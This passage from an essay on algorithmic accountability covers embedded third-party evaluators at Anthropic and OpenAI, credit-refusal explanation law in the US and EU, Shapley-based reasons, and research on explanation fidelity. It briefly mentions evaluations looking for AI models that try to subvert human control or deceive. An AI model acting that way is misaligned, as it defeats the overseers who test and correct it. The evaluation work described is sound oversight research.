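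A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, writing that the missing material could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case against publication does not justify refusing to show the report to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

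This exchange separates the stages that Bovens describes. METR has seen the evidence but can't impose a penalty. The committee has a duty to scrutinise the company and can question it in public, but hasn't seen the evidence. Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure seems right to me as far as it goes, and Kroll and colleagues rely on a similar one.

 A company that fears leaks could still object that every additional reader adds risk.

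OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It names four assessors, each with a different task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert human control, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives further terms of the Apollo agreement.

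| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

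Two of OpenAI's conditions restrict publication further. Under the first, Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, though it will examine at least one. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a forum will receive them, but the public won't. Under the second, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation, such as that a test was badly run, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

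In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that it is often employees who reveal an outsider's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can judge the audit as well as the company.

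A right to publish criticism means more once an evaluator has used it, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Anthropic could not keep that disagreement private.

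Independence is harder to establish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the October terms came out, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. Anthropic gave up its veto in the October terms, which answers part of this criticism, but a bank examiner's authority comes from law, and a bank cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

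### Appeals and sanctions

For someone refused a loan, the most direct test of accountability is whether a mistaken refusal gets reversed. Lenders could report the share of appeals that succeed, but a low share may mean either that the first decisions were good or that reviewers approve whatever the model decided. The figure also leaves out everyone who never appealed.

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them appeal and ten win. The success rate is 25%. A regulator then reviews a random sample of 200 of the other 960 and finds that 30 of them, or 15%, should have got the loan. That implies about 144 mistaken refusals among people who didn't appeal. If the reviewers decided all 40 appeals correctly, then

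share of mistakes corrected = 10 / (10 + 144) ≈ 6.5%

An appeals process with a decent success rate can therefore leave almost all mistakes uncorrected. The regulator has to re-examine the facts of the cases it samples, because a reviewer who only checks that the score comes from the right row of the table will uphold the immigrant's refusal every time.

Sanctions matter for mistakes that appeals don't correct. If correcting its records would cost the lender $200,000, and leaving them uncorrected carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $100,000 and the lender saves money by doing nothing. A forum can raise the fine or the chance of detection, which increases with better records and wider access for auditors.

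The evaluator agreements are weak by this test. The terms that Transluce lists let it take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but they include no penalty if OpenAI refuses. Byrne's letter to Anthropic sets a deadline but names no consequence for missing it. That leaves damage to a company's reputation, which can be a real sanction, but its strength depends on how much of the evidence the public sees.

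## Explanations owed to people refused credit or judged by software

An applicant who wants to appeal a refusal needs to know the reasons for it. American lenders have had to give reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. In Europe, data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions software makes about them. Lenders can't opt out of these duties, so the two laws are a good test of how much explanations contribute to accountability.

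### What an American refusal letter must contain

Lawyers call the refusal letter an *adverse action notice*. It must either state the "principal reasons" for the refusal or tell applicants that they have the right to ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of it. In that interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

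A lender that refuses credit based on a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a loan officer turned down an application that had passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Listing the factors that lowered the applicant's general credit score is not enough.

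The rules otherwise require little. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules set no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. American law therefore requires fidelity but not simulatability, since the letter need not enable anyone to predict the lender's next decision.

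A letter can accurately explain a refusal that is still wrong. The invented lender could accurately cite high debt and length of credit history as its reasons for refusing the immigrant with a long credit record abroad, because the model scored both.

Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons. The CFPB gives two examples. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum, and cite the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can make the same comparison with the average among all applicants.

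Both examples suit a model that scores each factor separately. The earlier points system gives a short history two points and each other mark one, and refuses anyone with three or more. People who only just pass have two points, from either a short history alone or both of the other marks. If these two groups are equally common, they average 1 point for history, 0.5 for late payments and 0.5 for debt. The applicant with all three marks has 2, 1 and 1, so the largest shortfall is on credit history. But the marks in the lender's table interact, so none has a score of its own. To use either example, the lender would first need a way to divide the total among the marks.

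### Withdrawn guidance and a changed rule

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The bureau gave three grounds in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted to issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was generally non-binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

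Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B did not change. A lender that uses a neural network still owes applicants accurate reasons. But the CFPB also announced that it would limit its own enforcement to areas where the law requires it. Other federal agencies and the states share some of its powers.

A second change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that fell more heavily on a protected group, even if it had not intended to discriminate. The bureau now says the Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's subjects. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule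 as proposed, effective 21 July.

The rule is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such challenge.

The effects test covered differences in refusal rates between groups, which a notice to one applicant cannot show. If most of the lender's applicants with short histories are immigrants, every letter citing a short history could be accurate without showing that the model refuses immigrants more often. Finding that pattern requires comparing many decisions. Another CFPB rule, from 1 May 2026, makes this harder for small-business loans because lenders no longer have to include their reasons for refusal in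 the data they report.

### Dividing a score among the reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select reasons when factors interact, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it, the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a *reference*, the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
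2. Find the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's score.
3. Starting from the reference, switch one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value and record how much the score changes. Do this for every possible order of the factors.
4. Average each factor's changes over all the orders. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons.

The averages are Shapley values, which divide the whole difference among the factors. A natural reference for the lender's applicant with all three marks is someone with none. The calculation below uses the raw scores.

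| Order in which the marks are added | Late payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debt, history | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Late payments, history, debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Debt, late payments, history | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Debt, history, late payments | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| History, late payments, debt | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| History, debt, late payments | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
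| Average | 0.233 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. High debt and short history tie for the largest share, but clearing the debt alone leaves a score of 0.6 and a refusal, while removing the short history alone gives 0.5 and an approval. If the lender uses these shares to decide which reasons are principal, its letter has to give both.

Nair and colleagues actually work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default. They prefer this scale because lenders typically fit their models on it, but say the method also works with probabilities. If we treat the lender's scores as probabilities, the shares on the log-odds scale are 1.58 for high debt, 1.51 for short history and 1.31 for late payments, so the tie is gone and debt comes first. Changing the scale can therefore change the first reason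 in the letter without changing any lending decision.

The researchers demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit-card data with ten predictors. They used a neural network to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refused anyone above 25%. Their reference had the 75th-percentile value of every predictor and a risk of 1.6%. For a refused applicant with a risk of 29.4%, the procedure attributed 59.5% of the difference in risk to the age of the oldest credit account and 31.2% to the number of credit inquiries in the past year.

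That applicant had missed approval by about 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the procedure divided up a difference of 3.24, almost fifteen times as much. Most of that difference was the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. A closer reference might have produced the same ranking, but the example can't establish that.

The shares also depend on whether related predictors are grouped. The model had three measures of overdue accounts, and the researchers recommend treating such predictors as one factor. For another refused applicant, the three separate shares added up to 4.546, but the combined factor received 4.476, and the share for the age of the oldest account rose from 1.565 to 1.785. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states that the Shapley value of a group usually differs from the sum of its members' values. Grouping also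 makes it harder to decide what to write in the letter. The applicant can't tell from a large share for revolving credit whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The shares can also add up exactly even if the lender picked an unsuitable reference.

### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues used this procedure to test their view that an explanation's purpose should determine how to measure its fidelity. They first proved that picking the factors with the largest shares is the same as picking the notice that scores best on a particular fidelity measure. For notices that name the same number of factors,

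fidelity of N = correlation between s(x) − s(x without D) and the share of N that is in D

where N is the set of factors in the notice, s is the score, x is the applicant, and D is a set of factors that the evaluator replaces with the reference's values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall furthest when D includes the factors it names. The measure gives some sets more weight than others, but with three factors all six possible sets count equally.

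| Marks cleared | New score | Fall in score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.8 | 0.1 | Refuse |
| High debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Short history | 0.5 | 0.4 | Approve |
| Late payments and high debt | 0.2 | 0.7 | Approve |
| Late payments and short history | 0.3 | 0.6 | Approve |
| High debt and short history | 0.4 | 0.5 | Approve |

A notice that names only high debt or only a short history gets a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for one that names only late payments. This ranking matches the Shapley shares, as the proof requires.

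This form separates two choices that the lender has to justify. One is the reference, which Shanklin and colleagues argue should be close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, one of the CFPB's examples uses people who only just passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows such a reference, though its developers used a distant one in their demonstration.

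In the lender's table, the approved profile closest to the approval threshold has late payments and high debt, with a score of 0.5. The applicant with all three marks differs from this profile only in credit history, so credit history receives the whole 0.4 difference in score. Using this profile as the reference breaks the tie in favour of the mark whose removal reverses the decision.

The argument for a nearby reference is persuasive, but the law allows one without requiring it. The CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, many of whom may be far from the approval cutoff. A lender that prefers a more distant reference can cite that example in its defence.

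The other choice, how to divide an effect that two factors produce together, remains open. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each factor in the combination, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

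Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also has a problem when factors overlap. Suppose a model adds a penalty when either of two marks is present, and an applicant has both. Removing one mark leaves the penalty in place, so this method would assign neither mark any responsibility for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law provides considerations on both sides but no rule for splitting joint effects. They leave the measure's other components, including its use of a correlation, for later work.

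The procedure also explains the score, whereas the law requires reasons for the refusal. If we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and repeat the Shapley calculation with the clean reference, a short history receives 0.67 and the other two marks 0.17 each. This version seems closer to the wording of the law, but it treats someone who narrowly missed approval the same as someone who missed it by a wide margin. The CFPB's own examples use scores, so a lender could reasonably defend either version.

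### Informing, deterring and guiding

What a good notice contains depends on its purpose. To help applicants find errors in their records, the lender could list all three marks, which would stay within the suggested limit of four reasons and let applicants check every entry. A real model may have hundreds of features, so its owner has to select which to list. The most useful ones to check are those whose correction would change the decision.

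The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments reasoned that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. This works only if the reasons they give are the real ones. Suppose the lender secretly refuses people from certain neighbourhoods if they score above 0.45. An applicant from one of them with late payments and high debt scores 0.5 and gets a letter citing those two marks. The model did score both, but the applicant would have been accepted if they lived elsewhere, and leaving out the neighbourhood breaks the rule. The applicant can't tell this from the letter. A regulator could, by finding people with the same marks and different results, so having to explain decisions deters a lender only to the extent that someone is likely to check.

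An applicant deciding what to do next needs to know which combinations of changes would lead to approval. Lengthening a credit history takes years. The only way to get approved without that wait is to clear both the debt and the late payments, which would lower the score to 0.2. A letter giving the top two reasons from the original Shapley calculation would cite debt and history but omit late payments.

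Nair and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose a reference that differs only in things the applicant can change. If the short history is held fixed, the nearest approved profile in the lender's table has no other marks. The procedure then gives high debt 0.45 and late payments 0.25. A letter based on these values would cite the right two marks for someone planning to reapply, but the lender should add that clearing only one leads to another refusal. American law doesn't require that sentence, because a lender need not say how a factor affected the result.

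### European rights to an explanation

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer in Austria, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company had told her that certain social and demographic data received equal weight. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had told her enough, and a second Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

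In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

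The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. The lender might then tell the applicant with all three marks that either a longer history or clearing both the late payments and the debt would have changed the result. An American notice doesn't have to include this. A letter giving only "length of credit history" as the reason could satisfy the CFPB, but it would hardly explain how the lender used the applicant's data.

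Companies can still object that a full explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data. They must then give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. This arrangement gives the applicant a short account and lets an official examine the formula behind it.

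The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer really makes the decision and uses the score as one consideration, the right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, unless other EU law already gives the person the same right. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

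It is less clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and leaves the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 no credit model legally belongs to the category Article 86 covers. This question doesn't affect applicants' rights under the GDPR.

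### Why a reason is not enough to contest a decision

Under the GDPR, people subject to fully automated decisions can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the explanation as mainly a way to help people use these rights, because they can't do so properly without understanding why the decision went against them.

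CK's case shows that people also need a way to check the explanations they receive. The information she was given, including her score, indicated very good credit, although the company's actual profile of her had led to the refusal. There were clear signs that the explanation was false, but she had no way to check it. The Austrian court that referred the case worried that a right to information would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect information undetected.

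That court had appointed an expert to say what a check would require. The expert's list included the data used about her, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To verify this, the expert also wanted the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Few applicants could use such a file, and it would raise questions about other people's privacy. But an official or an adviser could use it to check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

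An explanation that is true of one decision can also mislead someone who uses it to plan ahead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares many post-hoc explanations to simplified scientific models, such as Newton's physics, which work well within limits that experts know. A lay person who doesn't know those limits may apply an explanation too widely. If the lender's applicant has all three marks, an explanation could correctly rank late payments as the least important, but they would become the most important once the applicant paid off the debt.

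Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they find out through dialogue. They call for interactive methods that let people question a decision and contest it more easily. The lender could use the web page of tick boxes described earlier, which would help someone find the changes that matter. But a dispute about the facts, such as whether the immigrant's record abroad should count, still has to go to a person with the authority to overrule the model.

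### When the lender chooses the explanation

Lenders and refused applicants often want different things from an explanation. A lender may prefer a reason that stops further questions, and it has some room to find one because these methods leave some choices open. Each row below is a correct calculation from the same table, for the same applicant with all three marks.

| Method | Reason that comes first |
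|---|---|
| Add each mark alone to a clean record | Late payments (0.3) |
| Shapley, clean reference, log-odds | High debt (1.58) |
| Shapley, reference with only a short history, raw scores | High debt (0.45) |
| Shapley, reference with late payments and high debt, raw scores | Short history (0.4) |
| Remove each mark alone from the applicant | Short history (0.4) |

Suppose the lender fears that letters citing short credit histories will draw attention to how it treats immigrants. It can adopt the second method and send this applicant a letter about debt instead. If challenged, it can point out that the method comes from a published procedure and that the law doesn't prescribe another. The applicant would have to know about the alternatives to see that the lender had made a choice.

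Shanklin and colleagues connect this danger with a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and co-authors, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In such contexts, the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, and the ambiguity of post-hoc methods can let the provider choose explanations that are hard to contest. A fidelity test may not catch this, because several of the possible letters do well on some accepted measure.

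One remedy is to have lenders report how they select reasons and justify each choice, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend for any measure of fidelity. This would work better if lenders had to fix the method, scale and reference before seeing any applications, perhaps using the cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose for decision rules. A lender could still choose a convenient method at the start, but it couldn't switch methods between applicants. A regulator with access to the model could also repeat the calculation with other methods and ask about cases where the leading reason changes.

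Telling applicants how possible changes would affect their outcome leaves the lender less discretion. For the applicant with all three marks, the six rows of new scores and decisions are the same whichever method the lender prefers. But with hundreds of features, no letter could list every combination, so the lender would again have to choose which to include. Applicants might also use the results to manipulate their scores, so the lender could show the complete set to a court or regulator and give each applicant only the part that bears on their own case.

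A lender could also use a model without interactions. Nair and colleagues show that a difference is then easy to divide among the factors, because each one contributes the same amount whatever the order. In the points system, a short history therefore always ranks first when the applicant is compared with a clean reference. The lender still has some control over the explanation by choosing the reference. If it compares the applicant with an approved person who also has a short history, that factor contributes nothing, and the letter will cite late payments and debt.

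## Whether one scale can measure all the aims

A lender that can choose how to explain its loan refusals can also choose which test of those explanations to report. If one quantity could measure every aim, a regulator could prevent this by asking all lenders to report it. The best candidate is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs, since several research groups already define or measure fidelity this way.

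### The case for treating fidelity as help in prediction

Mayne and colleagues base their normalized simulatability gain on the principle that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. A gain of 1 means the explanation is perfectly faithful. They point out that LIME's simple models also have to predict a complex model's outputs. Kim and colleagues also score faithfulness by prediction. A language model reads the explanation, invents new cases and predicts what the explained model will do with them. The researchers then run the explained model on those cases to check the predictions.

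Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. Researchers had often tested faithfulness by training a program to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. If the predictor has to be a person, the same test measures simulatability. Hong and Roth adopt this view but also allow language models as judges.

On this account, the increase in accuracy that Hase and Bansal measured is a single scale for both aims. Fidelity is the increase for the best possible predictor, and simulatability is the increase for a person. The two are equal if the person can use all the information in the explanation, both tests use the same inputs, and the explanation doesn't give away the answers, but they can differ if any of these conditions fails.

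People often can't use everything an explanation contains. The invented lender could publish its table as a formula:

score = 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.2D + 0.1H − 0.1LD + 0.1LH + 0.4DH − 0.2LDH

Each letter is 1 if the applicant has that mark and 0 otherwise. A computer could predict every decision from this, but many applicants would learn nothing from it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English.

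Fidelity and simulation scores can differ because of the choice of inputs, even when readers apply the explanation perfectly. Suppose the explanation is that the lender refuses everyone with a short credit history and nobody else. If researchers check it against the six kinds of applicant who have late payments, high debt or both, it is right every time, so the fidelity score is 100%. If they then test readers on the two remaining kinds, applicants with no marks and applicants with only a short history, readers who trust the explanation get one of the two wrong, so the simulation score is 50%.

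Leaked answers cause the opposite problem. Software could highlight the top line of an application if the lender refused it and the bottom line if the lender approved it. Anyone who noticed the pattern could name every decision without learning anything about how the lender treats debt. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that real methods can develop such codes. Some methods train one network to select the important parts of an input and a second to predict the output from that selection. When the two learn together, the selection itself can encode the answer. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a method has access to the correct answer when it selects features, a few selected features can predict that answer better than all the features together, because the selection adds information about the answer.

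Even when all three conditions hold, this quantity measures only fidelity to behaviour. The points system described earlier makes the same decisions as the lender's table, so a description of either would help people predict those decisions equally well, although the two models calculate them differently. Researchers who test fidelity by prediction also need more than one number, because an explanation can be right about everything it covers but cover very little. For this reason, Kim and colleagues report informativeness separately from faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues report generality separately from precision.

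Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a better way to relate these quantities. They treat an explanation as information for a particular decision and distinguish the best performance that any agent could achieve with it, the part of that potential that people don't already achieve without it, and the measured effect of giving it to people. Suppose a debt adviser has to predict the lender's decisions for all eight kinds of applicant. An ideal reader of the table gets all eight right. An adviser who already assumes that two or more marks mean refusal gets seven right, so the table can add only one correct prediction. If advisers with the table still get seven right, its measured effect is zero. The measured effect can also be negative, as it seems to have been for people who saw the weights of the eight-feature apartment model. An explanation can't make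 an ideal reader perform worse, because they could ignore it.

### Six kinds of saliency map on three tasks

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) combines fidelity and comprehensibility into a single measure of usefulness. According to the paper, a complete account of an image classifier would be too complex for people to use, while a very simple one could mislead them. The most useful explanation should lie somewhere in between, and people's success at predicting the classifier should show which one it is.

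They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Each person worked on one of three tasks:

- *Huskies and wolves*: the classifier had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass.
- *Leaves*: these came from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- *Foxes*: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes in photographs from ImageNet.

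In the two animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, a control that Hase and Bansal also used. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups also saw saliency maps during training, but nobody saw them during the test. Participants could look back at stored training examples, so they had less to remember. Each person saw only one kind of map or none, which avoided the practice effects in Hase and Bansal's study.

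The researchers calculated

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

and combined the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The control map highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and used no information about the classifier.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
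| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The clearest gains were on huskies and wolves, where average accuracy was about 82% with Grad-CAM and 62% with no map. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly on this task. The gains on leaves were smaller, and statistically significant only for Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped on foxes.

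People who agree that usefulness is the right aim still have to choose a scale for it. By Colin and colleagues' ratio, SmoothGrad helped people more on the husky task (1.20) than Saliency did on leaves (1.13). But people without maps were already right about 75% of the time on leaves, which left less room to improve. The normalized gain, which divides each improvement by the largest one possible, is 0.32 for SmoothGrad on huskies and 0.39 for Saliency on leaves, reversing the order.

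The researchers measured fidelity by deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell, a test much like comprehensiveness. Performance on this test had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. The least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among the best on the deletion test.

A developer therefore shouldn't use the deletion score to predict which maps will help people. The result is much weaker evidence that fidelity doesn't matter, because only six methods contributed to each comparison and deletion tests have the faults described earlier. In addition, less faithful explanations led to worse predictions in Baer and colleagues' experiment, which varied only fidelity.

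A combined score also doesn't show a developer what to fix. A map with low usefulness may be wrong, too complicated or uninformative, and Colin and colleagues needed separate measures to investigate. They estimated each map's complexity from how well an ordinary image format could compress it, but simpler maps were clearly more useful on only one task. The best clue was that maps helped least where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. A map can show that a fox's ears mattered but not whether the classifier was responding to their width or their pointed tips.

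### What factor analysis finds

Instead of defining one scale in advance, researchers can collect many scores and look for a pattern. *Factor analysis* tries to explain the correlations among scores by a few unobserved quantities, called factors:

score j = λ_j1 F₁ + λ_j2 F₂ + … + error

Each λ is a *loading*, which measures how strongly a score is related to a factor. If the aims were all versions of one thing, a single factor should account for most of the variation the scores share.

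Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to give a different output. The researchers excluded ten of the 206 people who gave ratings. Each person rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities.

| Rating | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
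|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

The first factor accounts for 40.5% of the variance in the ratings, the first two for 56.9%, and all three for 65.9%. Five ratings load above 0.6 on the first factor, which gives some support for a single scale. But understandability loads mostly on a factor of its own, and the three factors together leave about a third of the variance unexplained.

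The first factor may also reflect little more than general approval. The same people gave all the ratings on one form, and someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything. The understandability question asked whether people had understood the phrasing, mainly to identify those with poor English, so it covered less than its name suggests.

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) provides stronger support for a common scale. It reports a single factor behind a questionnaire on learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, with every item loading above 0.5. A developer could reasonably use the total score to track how people experience an explanation system, but a false explanation might also score highly if it is well written.

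Schuff and colleagues analysed human ratings together with proxy scores on HotpotQA, a benchmark in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia passages and select the sentences that support each answer. These sentences serve as the explanation, and the usual proxy scores measure their overlap with the sentences people marked as supporting. The study covered ten real systems and five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or random supporting sentences. Seventy-five crowdworkers, five for each system, each judged 25 questions.

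The analysis sorted 20 scores and ratings into four factors. The proxy scores for correct answers shared a factor with people's ratings of correctness. The word and sentence counts formed another. The third included three proxy scores and people's ratings of the explanations' utility, usability and how well they showed where the answer came from. The benchmark's main ranking score, which combines answers and supporting sentences, fell on the fourth. No proxy score for explanations corresponded to any one human rating.

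This is a good reason to distrust the benchmark's ranking score as a measure of what users value, but it is weaker evidence about the number of dimensions. Fifteen systems are very few for sorting 20 scores into factors. Schuff and colleagues also tried 14 methods for choosing the number of factors. Four methods produced four factors, the most common result, and the rest produced anywhere from one to 19.

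Formal measures also seem to have more than one dimension. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) mathematically derives two factors, stability and sensitivity, and finds that popular measures of image explanations weight them differently. One measure could therefore give a higher score to a more stable method and another to a more sensitive one.

### What correlations can and cannot establish

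None of the studies of human ratings tested fidelity. Schuff and colleagues assumed that the explanations were faithful and examined only qualities that people can judge without access to the model. Domnich and colleagues asked people whether they trusted an explanation, which doesn't measure its fidelity. *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes faithfulness among eight qualities that a language model rated from 1 to 7. It finds that faithfulness is closely associated with transparency, and that actionability is only weakly related to the other qualities. These ratings measure how faithful the explanations seemed to the language model. A factor analysis can't show how fidelity relates to readability unless someone has measured both.

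The share of variance a factor accounts for also depends on which questions the researchers ask. Five of Domnich and colleagues' seven ratings load heavily on the first factor. If they had asked three more questions about phrasing, the second factor would have accounted for more of the variance in ratings of the same explanations.

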